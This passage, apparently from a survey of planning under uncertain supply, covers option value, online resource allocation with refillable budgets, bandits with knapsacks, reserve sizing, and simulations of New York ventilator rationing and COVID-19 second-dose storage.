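The proof fails if the chance of arrival can rise from one night to the next. Suppose a machine under repair has a 0.1 chance of returning tonight and, if it does not, a 0.5 chance tomorrow. Holding for one night gains 20 on average and costs 30, so a planner that looks only one night ahead cancels. Holding for up to two nights is worth −10 + 0.9 × 70 = 53, where 70 is the average net gain from the second night if the machine does not return on the first. Repairs and shipments with a minimum lead time often follow this pattern, so the planner must again look past the likely arrival.

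A planner that never updates its belief keeps holding the jobs, because its assumed chance of 0.54 is above the threshold every evening. It does well in the nine cases out of ten where the delivery exists, but when there is no delivery it loses 30 a night indefinitely. If it gave up after N nights, its average gain would be about 135 − 3N, which falls to zero at 45 nights.

Bayes' rule does not help a planner that starts out certain, because a belief of 1 stays at 1 after any number of empty nights. Overconfidence short of certainty does much less damage. A planner that starts at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.9 cancels after seven nights instead of four, and loses about 6 on average. Starting at 0.999, it cancels after nine nights and loses about 12. A planner should therefore always assign some probability to the supply not existing.

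### Options that expire while information improves

The two jobs stay open for as long as the planner pays for them, but many options disappear while the planner waits, as the rover's alternative plan did. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study such problems in *When to Commit and When to Defer* and call them maturing Markov decision processes. At each new stage, the planner knows more and at least one option has closed for good.

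Their main result concerns the actions that will still be available at the next stage, which they call persistent. It compares three values. J_now is the value of carrying out the best persistent action immediately. J_delay is the value of choosing one now but carrying it out after the news. J_adapt is the value of choosing after the news. The information gain is

δ = J_adapt − J_delay,

and the delay cost c is an upper bound on what the planner could lose by postponing any given persistent action. If c is no greater than δ, the planner can find a best decision by considering only the options about to expire, one of which is to end the stage and wait.

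By the definition of c, J_now is at most J_delay + c, so J_adapt exceeds J_now by at least δ − c. When δ ≥ c, waiting is at least as good as any persistent action taken now, and the planner can leave all of those actions for later.

This framework applies to the earlier version of the twelve-job example, in which a job started without a unit fails and loses 150. The planner can cancel both jobs or commit to running them, either tonight or in the morning. At an arrival probability of 0.6, J_now is 1,000, J_delay is 970 and J_adapt is 1,090. The planner should wait, because the information gain of 120, which equals the quasi-option value, exceeds the delay cost of 30.

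The test can miss cases in which waiting is right. If the probability is 0.95, the news rarely changes anything and the information gain falls to 15, while the delay cost is still 30, so the test leaves the choice open. Yet waiting earns 1,160, compared with 1,145 for the best commitment tonight. The delay cost of 30 comes from postponing a cancellation, which the planner would not choose at that probability.

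For such cases, Liu and colleagues have a further theorem, in which the planner keeps the expiring options and adds any persistent action worth more than the best of them. The theorem is true almost by definition, and it saves work only if the planner can estimate the values of these actions without solving the whole problem. Liu and colleagues estimate the values with upper and lower bounds.

The theorem also assumes that every persistent action will still be possible after the news, whatever the news is. That is reasonable when supply can only rise. If capacity might fall overnight, a job that could run tonight may be impossible to run in the morning, so the planner cannot apply the test to it.

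### Tests with a shop's orders

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated shop that orders stock every week. The shop is uncertain about demand rather than supply, but the decision about timing is similar. A cheap supplier takes orders only on Monday, while a more expensive one takes them until Thursday. The forecast of the next week's demand is right 58% of the time on Monday and 80% on Thursday. Orders from the more expensive supplier cost the same on either day and arrive the following Monday either way, so the shop loses nothing by waiting until Thursday to place them.

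The researchers trained ordering policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Some policies could order from either supplier on Monday, while others had to wait until Thursday to order from the more expensive one. Over ten pairs of training runs, the restricted policies earned an average of 132.5 more than the unrestricted ones, or about 6%, with a 95% interval from 56.6 to 213.0. In a version with daily orders and longer training, the gain was 214.6, or about 11%, with an interval from 95.8 to 350.6.

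These gains come from easier learning. Removing options can never improve the best possible plan, so an exact optimiser gains nothing from the restriction. Liu and colleagues also tested the restriction on a problem in which a company moves cash between five accounts under uncertain demand. The restriction improved the learned policies by 117.7, and even a program that chose at random gained 69.5. A planner that solved an optimisation problem at each step chose the same transfers with or without the restriction, so it gained nothing. With ten accounts it gained 10.0, but only because it planned on a single forecast, which is an approximation when demand is uncertain.

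Waiting until Thursday became costly when the researchers added a surcharge to late orders and cut the cheap supplier's capacity. They calculated exactly how much always waiting would lose in the final week of ordering, and separately trained policies for the full 13 weeks. The two right-hand columns therefore cover different periods, and only the signs of their amounts are comparable.

| Surcharge per late unit | Exact loss from always waiting | Learned policies' gain from always waiting |
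|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 43.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 179.0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 209.9 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 22.6 | −91.2 |

The exact calculation shows that always waiting begins to lose money at a surcharge of about 0.54. At a surcharge of 1, a shop with 60 units in stock and a forecast of high demand should order 16.8 units from the more expensive supplier on Monday. That plan is worth 219.7, while any plan without an early order from that supplier is worth at most 214.6. At this surcharge, the learned policies still did best when they were required to always wait, and they benefited from that rule up to a surcharge of 2. With limited training, they gained more from having fewer choices than they lost by giving up some of the best ones.

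The more flexible rule, which restores early orders as options when the bounds cannot rule them out, followed the theory closely. In final-week tests, it earned slightly less than always waiting when the surcharge was 0.5, slightly more when it was 1, and 22.3 more when it was 3. A planner that can compute an exact answer does not need either rule. One that learns from experience can benefit from a simple rule about what to postpone, but it should check what postponement costs before applying the rule without exceptions.

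Agents can also have reason to act before waiting when some of their options will expire. In simulated mazes, agents looked for treasure while rockfalls closed rooms and new clues narrowed down its location. In 70% of runs in the larger maze, unrestricted agents ended the first stage before using the rooms that were about to close. Restricted agents did so in 9% of runs and collected more than twice as many chests while rewards were high.

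### What the models cost and how they go wrong

Planning takes much more computation when the state includes supply. According to the survey by de Nijs and colleagues, the time to solve Bellman's equation grows with the number of time steps, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. A battery with 100 possible charge levels multiplies the number of states by 100 and the work by up to 10,000. A second resource with 100 levels multiplies both by the same factors again. *Adaptive Stochastic Resource Control* (Csáji and Monostori, 2014) treats exact solutions as impractical for realistic scheduling problems of this kind and uses approximations that learn from simulated runs.

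Adding shared random capacity to the model takes less computation if the capacity has few levels, because each heater's number of states is multiplied only by the number of levels. The method that never exceeds the limit is still slow, since its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of devices, time steps and supply levels. The method that limits average use scales much better.

Hidden causes are harder still because a belief about many unknown facts is a long list of probabilities that can take infinitely many values. Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. The uncertain delivery is easy to handle because the planner's belief about it is a single number that falls after each night without a delivery.

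The extra computation does not always improve results. The survey reports that in the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, a planner that ignored the uncertainty and simply replanned did best on most problems. It presents this as a sign of how hard it is to design tests in which uncertainty matters. It also describes uncertainty about the limits themselves as especially understudied, so there is little evidence about which of these methods works best when supply changes.

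All of them depend on a model of supply, and small errors in it can have large effects near a threshold. Suppose the uncertain delivery arrives with probability 0.6 each night, but the planner believes the probability is 0.2. It then holds the jobs for up to five nights instead of four and loses only about 1 on average. If it believes the probability is 0.16, its estimate for the first night is 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144, just below the threshold, so it cancels at once and loses the whole 120. If it then stops checking for deliveries, it will never find out that it was wrong.

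The planner can also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty night. If the supplier does not deliver at weekends, an empty Saturday and Sunday are not evidence about whether the delivery exists. A planner that counts them as evidence may cancel after two weekdays and a weekend, when its belief that the delivery exists should still be 0.59 and holding the jobs is still worth 50. The planner has to know whether a delivery could have come on a given night before it updates on that night being empty.

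## Pricing supply while it is spent and refilled

The twelve-job planner can see every job that needs a unit, but many planners see only the current request and must accept or refuse it before the next one arrives. For example, an advertiser bids for one page view at a time, and a cloud service answers each customer in turn. Researchers call this online resource allocation. The planner knows what the current request is worth and how much supply it would use, but not what later requests will offer. It can run out before the good requests arrive, or save supply for good requests that never come.

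### A price that follows spending

*The Best of Many Worlds* (2020) handles this with a shadow price for each resource, the planner's running estimate of what one more unit is worth. If a budget B has to last T rounds, the planner can spend ρ = B/T a round on average. In round t it takes the action x with the highest value of

f(x) − λ·b(x),

where f(x) is the reward, b(x) the consumption and λ the list of prices. It then changes each price to

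max(0, λ + η(b(x) − ρ)),

where η is a step size. Spending more than ρ raises the price, and spending less lowers it.

Suppose a service has 20 units for 100 rounds, so ρ is 0.2. Each request uses one unit and is worth between 0 and 1. The price starts at zero and η is 0.5.

| Round | Value of request | Price | Value minus price | Decision | New price | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | accept | 0.40 | 19 |
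| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 | refuse | 0.30 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | accept | 0.70 | 18 |

Because its price starts at zero, the planner mistakenly accepts a request worth 0.30 and then refuses a better one. But the price soon limits its spending. Each acceptance raises the price by 0.4 and each refusal lowers it by 0.1, so the price stays level only if the planner accepts one request in five, which is what its budget allows. The planner doesn't need to forecast requests. If good ones become more common, acceptances push the price up until the planner accepts only the best fifth.

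### When pausing restores supply

In this basic method, supply can only run down. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi, 2026) allows actions with negative consumption, such as ending a task to recover its memory. It assumes that the planner can always pause, which earns no reward but restores at least β units of every resource.

If β is 0.1, a refusal in the example counts as a pause, which adds 0.1 to the budget and lowers the price by 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15. The planner also becomes slightly choosier at any given price. It accepts only requests worth more than 1.1 times the price, because accepting one means forgoing the 0.1 units it would gain by pausing.

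Refills can push the price too low. Suppose the planner has spent almost everything, the price is 0.80, and recovering one unit takes about ten pauses. If the planner lowered the price by 0.15 at each pause, the price would reach zero after six. Once it had recovered a unit, the planner would spend it on the next request, even one worth 0.01, and be empty again.

The algorithm by Chiefari and colleagues prevents this with two rules. The planner must pause whenever it has less than one unit of any resource, and it leaves all prices unchanged during these pauses. Because no action can use more than one unit of any resource, the planner's budget never falls below zero. In the example, the price is still 0.80 when the planner resumes, and it waits for a request worth more than 0.88.

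With several resources, a refill of one can also hide the loss of another. If memory and disk space both have a price of 0.5, an action that uses a unit of memory and frees a unit of disk space has a net price of zero. The planner will take that action even when the reward is tiny and memory is nearly gone. The forced pause still prevents overspending, but the planner may then lose many rounds to pausing. Chiefari and colleagues prove that the prices adjust well enough to limit this loss.

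### How much the planner is sure to earn

The strength of the guarantee depends on how requests are generated. If each is drawn independently from one unknown distribution, the planner's regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret here is the shortfall from the best plan in hindsight that keeps total use within the budget.

An adversary that chooses the requests can do far more damage, for example by sending poor ones until the planner has spent its supply and good ones afterwards. In that case the algorithm guarantees only a share of the benchmark, known as a competitive ratio. The benchmark is also harder to match, because it is the most that anyone could earn with unlimited supply. The guaranteed share, before subtracting a loss that again grows with √T, is

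α = (ρ + β)/(1 + β).

To see why, suppose a planner copies the benchmark's action in a randomly chosen share α of rounds and pauses in the rest. At worst, each copied action uses a full unit, so average net use per round is α − (1 − α)β. Setting this equal to ρ gives the formula. With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, α is 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27. Over 100 rounds, the planner starts with 20 units and recovers about 7 more in 73 pauses, which is enough for 27 full-unit actions. Chiefari and colleagues prove that their algorithm does at least as well as this planner, apart from the √T loss.

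The table shows the guarantee for other values of β, with one resource and ρ = 0.2. The last two columns give the main part of the upper limit on the loss.

| β | Guaranteed share | Loss limit if β is known | Loss limit if β is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 60√T | 60√T |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 40√T | 43√T |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 17√T | 32√T |
| 1 | 0.60 | 10√T | 31√T |

Even if a pause restores a whole unit, the share is only 0.60, because the planner earns nothing while it pauses. Knowing β helps the planner choose a better step size, but this matters little when β is small.

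These guarantees are informative only over long runs. At β = 0.1, the limit on the loss exceeds the highest possible total reward until about 1,600 rounds. Against an adversary, the guaranteed total stays below zero until about 21,600 rounds, even if every request is worth the maximum of 1. Over a million rounds, the limit is about 40,000, or 4% of the highest possible total reward. The algorithm may do much better in short runs, but Chiefari and colleagues offer proofs and no simulations, so there is no evidence either way.

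### Refills from outside

Solar power reaches a battery whether or not the planner pauses, but a full battery can't store any more of it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) study such refills in *Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*. One of their examples is an AI service that runs partly on solar power and chooses a larger or smaller model for each task, trading accuracy against energy.

Their basic algorithm ignores refills when it sets prices, comparing consumption only with the original ρ, but it accepts a request if the stock, including any refill, can cover it. Counting refills in the price would create the same danger of low prices. If the planner in the example added a delivery of 5 units to that round's allowance, the price would drop by an extra 2.5, which would take it to zero from any level in the table.

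If at most one unit is spent per round, this algorithm guarantees a share ρ of the benchmark in long runs, or 0.20 in the example. Refills do not improve this guarantee. Yang and colleagues show that no algorithm can do better without further assumptions, because an adversary could send the only refill in the last round, along with a worthless request.

The guarantee improves if some minimum amount arrives every T* rounds. A second algorithm by Yang and colleagues divides the run into periods, each twice as long as the one before. It saves the refills from one period and treats them as a fixed budget in the next. Doubling the lengths keeps the number of periods small, which limits the total loss from relearning prices in each one.

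Suppose at least one unit arrives every ten rounds, the same average rate as β = 0.1. The guaranteed share is then 0.25 if the store has enough spare room. The refill adds only 0.05 to the per-round budget because the planner spreads it over twenty rounds instead of ten. If the store starts full, early refills may not fit, and the share is 0.23. A refill that comes on request guarantees 0.27. That figure is measured against a stricter benchmark, because Yang and colleagues compare their planner with the best plan that respects the supply limits.

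Because storage is capped, the planner's spending also affects how much new supply it can store, even when deliveries seem independent of what it does. If a battery holds 20 units and already has 19, a delivery of 5 adds only one. A planner that saves energy through the morning may lose most of what the midday sun would have added.

Yang and colleagues also combine their cautious algorithms with a trained model that suggests how much to spend. The planner follows the suggestion as closely as it can while ensuring that it earns at least a chosen share of what the cautious algorithm would, less a fixed allowance. It can hold less stock than the cautious algorithm would only if it has already earned enough to cover whatever the missing stock might still bring in.

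Sellers of many products can get a much higher guarantee. Feng, Niazadeh and Saberi (2025), in *Robustness of Online Inventory Balancing to Inventory Shocks*, model a shop that chooses which products to show each customer. New stock arrives unpredictably, and rented items come back after a fixed time. When the shop compares products, it multiplies each one's price by

(e − e^(1−x))/(e − 1),

where x is the fraction of its stock that remains. A product with half its stock left counts at 62% of its price, so the shop tends to save whatever is running low.

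New deliveries make the fraction x ambiguous. If a product started with 100 units, has 10 left and receives 10 more, a pooled count gives 20 out of 110, and the product counts at 26% of its price. Feng and colleagues instead treat each delivery as a separate batch and use the fraction left in the fullest batch, so the product counts at its full price. They hold back small deliveries until they add up to a batch of roughly the square root of the initial stock. With large initial stocks, this method guarantees about 63% of the benchmark, and no method can guarantee more, even without new deliveries. Three simpler ways of extending the older rule can guarantee no more than 50%, 53% and 55%.

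The 63% depends on fixed prices. Each product in the shop always sells for the same amount, but in the main example an adversary can offer the planner 0.01 for a unit now and 1 for the same unit later.

### Learning only after acting

So far, the planner has seen each request's value and consumption before deciding. But a scheduler that runs unfamiliar programs may learn how much memory a program needs only by running it. Problems in which the planner sees only the result of the action it took are called bandit problems, after slot machines, and the version with limited resources is called "bandits with knapsacks".

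*Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (Kumar and Kleinberg, 2022) introduced refills to this model. If the planner knows the distribution of rewards and refills, its regret stays below a constant however long it runs. If it has to learn the distribution, the bound on its regret grows with the logarithm of T. That logarithmic bound also depends on how far apart the options are, and can become very large when two are almost equally good, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks*. Their bound grows faster, with √T, but doesn't depend on that gap.

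Bernasconi and colleagues also cover requests chosen by an adversary, and their guaranteed share is again (ρ + β)/(1 + β). Their guarantee is weaker, though, because it is a share of what the best single action would earn if repeated in every round, while the benchmark used by Chiefari and colleagues can change its action each round. Suppose two actions alternate, with one worth 1 and the other 0 in each round. Repeating either action earns an average of 0.5 a round, and switching between them earns 1. A share of 0.27 therefore guarantees about 0.14 a round under the first benchmark and 0.27 under the second.

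When requests are random, Bernasconi and colleagues require only that a pause restore β on average, whereas Chiefari and colleagues require it to do so every time and leave the weaker condition as an open problem.

A steady allowance is a special case of a refillable budget. In *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025), the planner's total spending must stay within its total allowance so far at every round. This is the same as starting with nothing and receiving a fixed amount each round, so the planner has to save before it can take an action that uses more than one round's allowance.

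### An unknown number of requests

The target ρ = B/T requires the planner to know how many requests will come. Suppose it has 200 units and expects between 1,000 and 10,000 requests. If it plans for 10,000 but only 1,000 come, it will use about 20 units and waste 180. If it plans for 1,000 but 10,000 come, it will have nothing for the last 9,000.

Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022) show in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty* that a planner that commits to one guess of the run's length can guarantee at most 1/√k of the benchmark, where k is the ratio of the longest possible run to the shortest. In this example, that limit is 0.32. A common remedy in other learning problems is to plan for a short run, then start again with a plan for one twice as long. This fails with a fixed budget because the planner tries to spend all of it under the first plan.

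Balseiro and colleagues propose spending targets that fall over time. A simple schedule guarantees 1/(1 + ln k) in long runs. In the example, it spends 0.061 units a round for the first 1,000 rounds, then gradually less, down to 0.006 by round 10,000. At k = 10 it guarantees 0.30, no better than the limit for a good guess, but at k = 100 it guarantees 0.18, compared with at most 0.10 for a guess. Optimising the schedule raises the guarantee considerably, to 0.54 for runs of between 10 and 100 rounds. A planner with a forecast of the run's length can shift the schedule towards it while keeping a minimum guarantee, much as the ski-rental rules do.

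No schedule removes the problem entirely. Balseiro and colleagues prove that the best possible guarantee falls towards zero as k grows, even if all requests are identical and the planner knows what they are.

### One large delivery

A guaranteed refill of β at every pause differs from a single delivery that may or may not come. Suppose the planner has 200 units for 1,000 rounds, and 300 more may arrive halfway through. Pausing does not bring them, so β is zero and the guaranteed share stays at 0.20. If the delivery comes and the planner keeps its old target, it will still spend about 0.2 units a round and finish with roughly 300 unused.

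The planner can fix part of this by resetting the target when the units arrive. With about 400 units for 500 rounds, the new target is 0.8. But it can't recover the requests it refused earlier. A planner that was sure of the delivery would have spent all 200 of its original units in the first half, at 0.4 a round. How far to move the first-half target from 0.2 towards 0.4 depends on the probability of the delivery, which the price rule doesn't use. A planner with a usable estimate of that probability should put it into a scenario tree or Markov decision process instead.

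### When waiting or refusing has a cost

If the twelve jobs had arrived as requests in this model, the planner would have had to refuse two of them immediately. It could not have kept them open overnight, and keeping them open was worth 90. The guarantees don't easily extend to a "hold" action, because holding a job costs 15 and Chiefari and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative.

Bernasconi and colleagues meet the same difficulty with a shopkeeper who can either open the shop or close it and pay to restock. If conditions are random, they add a constant to every reward so that none is negative, and the regret guarantee still holds. This fails against an adversary. Suppose the best possible total over 1,000 rounds is 100, and the planner adds 1 to each round's reward. The best total becomes 1,100, and the planner is guaranteed 27% of that, or about 300. Subtracting the added 1,000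 leaves a guarantee of about −700. Bernasconi and colleagues leave open the case of negative rewards against an adversary.

Harm from refusals raises the same problem. If refusing a request causes a loss, the planner can add that loss to the value of accepting. It will then compare individual requests correctly, but a guaranteed share of the total, which now includes these added losses, may still allow a great deal of harm. Low regret doesn't rule out such harm either, because it limits only the sum of the losses. The limit of 40,000 over a million rounds would allow the planner to refuse 40,000 requests of the highest value.

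During the forced pause after it runs down its supply, the planner in the example may refuse every request for up to ten rounds, however urgent. If refusing some requests would do lasting harm, the planner needs to reserve supply for them before it runs low.

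## Reserves and rationing rules: ventilators and vaccines

A planner with supply in reserve can meet an urgent request without waiting for a delivery, but the reserved units go unused in the meantime. Inventory theory, the branch of operations research that deals with stocks, gives a rule for how large the reserve should be. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals and governments had to decide how many ventilators and vaccine doses to hold in reserve, and researchers have since simulated how several rules would have performed.

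### How much to keep in reserve

Suppose a computing service has promised to run twelve jobs tomorrow. It expects twelve units of capacity, but some may fail to arrive. The probability is 0.5 that no units will be missing, 0.2 that one will be, and 0.1 each for two, three and four. Tonight the planner can rent spare units for 15 each. It loses 100 for every job it cannot run.

The planner can consider one spare at a time. It will need the third spare, for example, only if at least three units are missing. A spare is worth renting if

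100 × P(the planner will need it) > 15.

| Spare unit | Chance that the planner needs it | Gain from adding it | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 15 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 55 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −5 | 50 |

The best reserve is three units. A planner that prepared for the average shortfall of 1.1 units would rent one spare and gain 35, while a planner that prepared for the worst case would rent four and gain 50. The probability threshold is 0.15, the same as for keeping a job open overnight, because both decisions compare a cost of 15 with a loss of 100.

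Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Let u be the net loss for each unit the planner is short, and o the cost of each unit left over. The reserve should be the smallest R for which

P(shortfall ≤ R) ≥ u/(u + o).

In the example, o is 15 and u is 85, because a spare that costs 15 would have prevented a loss of 100. The reserve should therefore be enough in at least 85% of cases. Two spares are enough in 80% of cases and three in 90%.

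*Multi-resource investment strategies* (Harrison and Van Mieghem, 1999) extends the newsvendor rule to firms that use several resources together. The paper studies uncertain demand, but the reasoning also applies to uncertain supply. It finds that the best plan often holds resources in proportions that no single outcome would use in full. A ventilator, for example, needs a bed and trained staff. If staff are the most expensive resource, a hospital may do well to apply the newsvendor rule to staffing and keep plenty of beds and ventilators.

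### Back-up suppliers and partial refunds

The right protection depends on how supply fails. Inventory theorists call it random yield when part of an order turns out to be unusable, and a disruption when nothing arrives for a while.

Suppose two jobs each need one working unit, and each unit ordered has an independent 0.6 chance of working. Two units will run 1.2 jobs on average, three will run 1.58, four 1.80 and five 1.90. If each job is worth 100 and each unit costs 15, the planner should order four, because the fourth adds 21 to the expected value and the fifth only 11. But if the whole order arrives or fails together, with the same 0.6 chance of arriving, ordering ten units runs no more jobs on average than ordering two. Extra orders protect against random yield, but the planner needs units already in store or from another source to protect against a disruption.

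Buying from two suppliers is called dual sourcing. Usually one is cheap and the other is faster or more reliable, like the two suppliers of the simulated shop in an earlier section. In the original twelve-job example, two free units arrive overnight with probability 0.6. Suppose a back-up supplier charges 10 per unit tonight for the right to buy that unit for 50 in the morning. The planner uses this right only if the free units fail to come, so each unit under contract gains

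0.4 × (100 − 50) − 10 = 10.

Two such units raise the value of waiting from 1,090 to 1,110. The planner can also promise all twelve jobs to its customers tonight, because they are certain to run.

An order the planner can partly undo, like the refundable units in an earlier section, has the same effect and value. Paying 20 now and perhaps 100 later is equivalent to paying 120 now and perhaps getting 100 back, with the 20 serving as an insurance premium in both cases.

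A backup supplier helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the main supplier. If two suppliers each deliver with probability 0.6 and are independent, at least one will deliver with probability 0.84. If both depend on the same factory, the probability stays at 0.6. The planner also needs enough stock to cover the backup supplier's lead time.

Partial refunds also affect when a planner should change its reserve. Suppose the planner in the first example gets 5 back for each spare it gives up tonight. It should add a spare only if the chance of needing it is above 0.15, and give one up only if that chance is below 0.05. With the same forecast, a planner that starts with no spares should therefore rent three, while one that already has four should keep them all, because the fourth is worth 10 on average and would bring in only 5. Harrison and Van Mieghem describe a "stay-put region"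 of this kind for several resources at once.

### New York's ventilator guideline

Hospitals write rationing rules for ventilators in advance because a patient who cannot breathe unaided cannot wait overnight while the hospital finds out how many are available.

New York State's 2015 guideline ranks patients by their SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24 and measures how badly six organ systems are failing. High-priority patients get ventilators first, then medium-priority patients, and low-priority patients get one only if any are left. Each patient keeps the ventilator for a trial period, after which the hospital reassesses them and may give it to someone else.

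In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) applied the guideline to one hospital system's records from spring 2020. The system had owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic, not counting anaesthesia machines. The researchers fixed the limit at 250, or 95% of that stock, and rationing began when more patients than that needed a ventilator. The simulated crisis started on 31 March, lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients. In reality, all of them received a ventilator, so the researchers knew who had survived with one. They assumed that anyone without one would die. Because the guideline breaks ties by lottery, they ran the simulation 10,000 times.

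On average, about 164 patients went without a ventilator, including 154 who lost one they were already using. In reality, 44.4% of the 164 survived, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who received the withdrawn ventilators. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but there was no sign that the guideline moved ventilators to patients more likely to live.

These figures combine the loss from choosing the wrong patients with the loss from the limit itself. If the limit really had been fixed, leaving the 154 ventilators where they were would have saved about 71 people, but about 53 new patients would have died as a result, for a net gain of roughly 18 lives. This estimate ignores how long each patient needed a ventilator. As for the limit, about 73 of the patients who went without a ventilator in the simulation survived in reality, because the hospitals had enough machines for everyone.

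The guideline performed badly because it selected at random among low-priority patients. Nearly half of those selected had been on a ventilator for at least a week and were either moderately ill or stable without improving, and 60.6% of this group survived in reality. Walsh and colleagues also tested a version that ranks low-priority patients by current SOFA score. This version took ventilators from, or withheld them from, more patients (about 188), but only 25.3% of them had survived in reality. Better ranking therefore reduced the number of survivors denied a ventilator by roughly a third, from 73 to about 47.

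A simulation from Rochester, New York, also suggests that the number of ventilators matters more than the order in which patients receive them. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, used records of 3,707 hospital admissions to compare six rules, without reassessing patients later. With one ventilator for every two patients, survival fell from 72.6% to 36.3% under a lottery. A rule based on New York's guideline saved 13 more patients per thousand than the lottery, for a survival rate of 37.6%. Giving priority to younger patients, which many people would consider discriminatory, produced the highest rate, 39.2%. The simulated shortage was extreme, and changing the rule prevented only a small share of the resulting deaths.

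### How the number of ventilators grew

The hospitals in the New York study soon passed the simulated limit of 250 ventilators, which was 71.8% of the number in use at the actual peak (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Simulating crisis triage*). At that peak, they were therefore ventilating about 348 patients at once, 85 more than their old stock would have allowed. Even then, only 58% of the hospital system's ventilators were in use, according to NYU Langone's own account, *Prudent plan helps some COVID-19 patients avoid ventilators*. If both figures count the same machines, the system had about 600, more than twice its old stock. Its doctors also reduced demand by treating some patients with high-flow oxygen first.

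Other hospitals in the city expanded just as quickly. *Patient care in rapid-expansion intensive care units during the COVID-19 pandemic crisis* (Basem, Roth and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital with 109 intensive-care beds that added 60 more in operating and recovery rooms. The hospital converted the rooms in less than ten days and used anaesthesia machines as ventilators. Alexander Peters reported in the *Harvard Medical School Department of Global Health and Social Medicine COVID-19 seminar* series that its parent network, which normally had 420 intensive-care beds, had about 760 COVID patients on ventilators at the peak. In the Bronx, Montefiore Medical Center went from about 100 intensive-care beds to 306, according to *Teamwork and Leadership Under Fire at the Epicenter of the COVID-19 Epidemic*.

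These hospitals had to act before they ran short. In the hospital system that Walsh and colleagues studied, patients were using 28% of the ventilators two weeks before the simulated crisis, 61% one week before, and 78% five days before. A hospital that needed ten days to convert its operating rooms had to begin while many of its ventilators were still idle.

Added capacity may also be worse than the original. Bottiroli, Calini and colleagues (2021) report in *The repurposed use of anesthesia machines to ventilate critically ill patients* that 12 of 17 patients on anaesthesia machines in a Milan hospital died within 60 days, compared with 27 of 72 on standard ventilators. The difference remained after adjusting for other risk factors, although 17 patients is a small sample. Basem and colleagues found no worse outcomes in the converted rooms in New York, but that comparison is biased in favour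 of the new rooms. The hospital avoided sending them patients who needed dialysis, and 60 of the 66 patients treated there also spent time in a standard unit. An anaesthesia machine is still far better than no machine, but a cautious planner might count it as half a ventilator, since 29% of the Milan patients on one survived, compared with 63% on a standard ventilator.

### What the ventilator study leaves open

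The researchers ran the simulation knowing that the expansion had worked. Hospitals in March 2020 could not have known that it would, so the simulation does not show that they should have counted on getting more ventilators. Some attempts to get more failed. New York City paid $8.26 million in advance for 130 ventilators that never arrived, and the supplier kept $1.86 million of the money, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Stringer Investigation* (2021). A new supplier is a poor back-up when every hospital is looking for the same machine, because the surge that causes the shortage also makes the supplier less likely to deliver. Converting operating rooms was safer because the hospitals already had the rooms and the anaesthesia machines.

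The guideline only ranks patients. Walsh and colleagues chose the fixed limit themselves to create a realistic shortage. The real hospitals had enough ventilators every day, so a planner could have avoided the simulated withdrawals without a forecast, by counting the available ventilators each morning. The hospitals needed forecasts earlier, when they had to decide how many rooms to convert and how many staff to retrain.

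The size of the shortage also varied from day to day. In the simulation, as many as 29 patients lost or were denied ventilators under the guideline on one day, and fewer than one, on average, on two others. Patients who recover or die free their ventilators, so supply can rise without new purchases. A rule based only on today's shortage may withdraw a ventilator from a patient a day before another becomes free. Keeping that patient on the ventilator has option value only if the patient waiting for it can survive until then, perhaps on high-flow oxygen or a transport ventilator.

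Some of the simulation's assumptions could make rationing look better or worse than it would have been. Many SOFA scores were incomplete, and the researchers treated missing parts as normal, which made some patients look healthier than they were. They also assumed that every patient without a ventilator would die. In some runs, the 2026 study by Walsh and colleagues instead assumes that only 70% or 90% of the patients who survived in reality would die if they lost a ventilator.

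That study is designed to compare eight rules, including a lottery, first come first served, and guidelines from several American states and Canada. It covers 2,365 patients, with 10,000 runs for each rule, but the researchers have not yet published the survival results. They again start rationing at 250 ventilators, which they describe as the point beyond which hospitals could not sustain care, although the same hospitals went on to ventilate almost a hundred more patients than that. The comparison should show which rule chooses patients best under a fixed limit. To show when a hospital should start rationing, the simulation would have to make it random whether the limit rises during a run.

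### Storing a second dose for everyone

The first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States required two doses, three or four weeks apart. Early in 2021, officials had to decide whether to store a second dose for everyone who received a first one. *Should we allocate more COVID-19 vaccine doses to non-vaccinated individuals?* (Ben Chaouch, Lo and Wong, 2022) simulated this choice with random interruptions to supply.

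The model includes two vaccines, loosely based on those of Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech. Deliveries begin on 15 December 2020 and grow steadily over 90 days to 1.5 million doses a day. Each vaccine's supply fails at random, once every 30 days on average. It then drops to zero for 0 to 14 days, with every length equally likely, and resumes at its previous level. An interruption of a week or more has a 50% chance of raising the final delivery rate by 5%, since a factory may have closed to expand. The model also assumes that 1% of unused doses spoil each day.

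The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with interruptions and counted deaths up to 1 August 2021. The table shows how many lives each policy saved compared with no vaccination.

| Policy | Lives saved without interruptions | Average lives saved with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Store a second dose for each first dose | 8,876 | 6,609 |
| Store nothing, but give second doses first to people who are due | 11,631 | 8,759 |
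| Give half of all doses to new people | 11,632 | 8,793 |
| Give all doses to new people | 13,859 | 10,497 |

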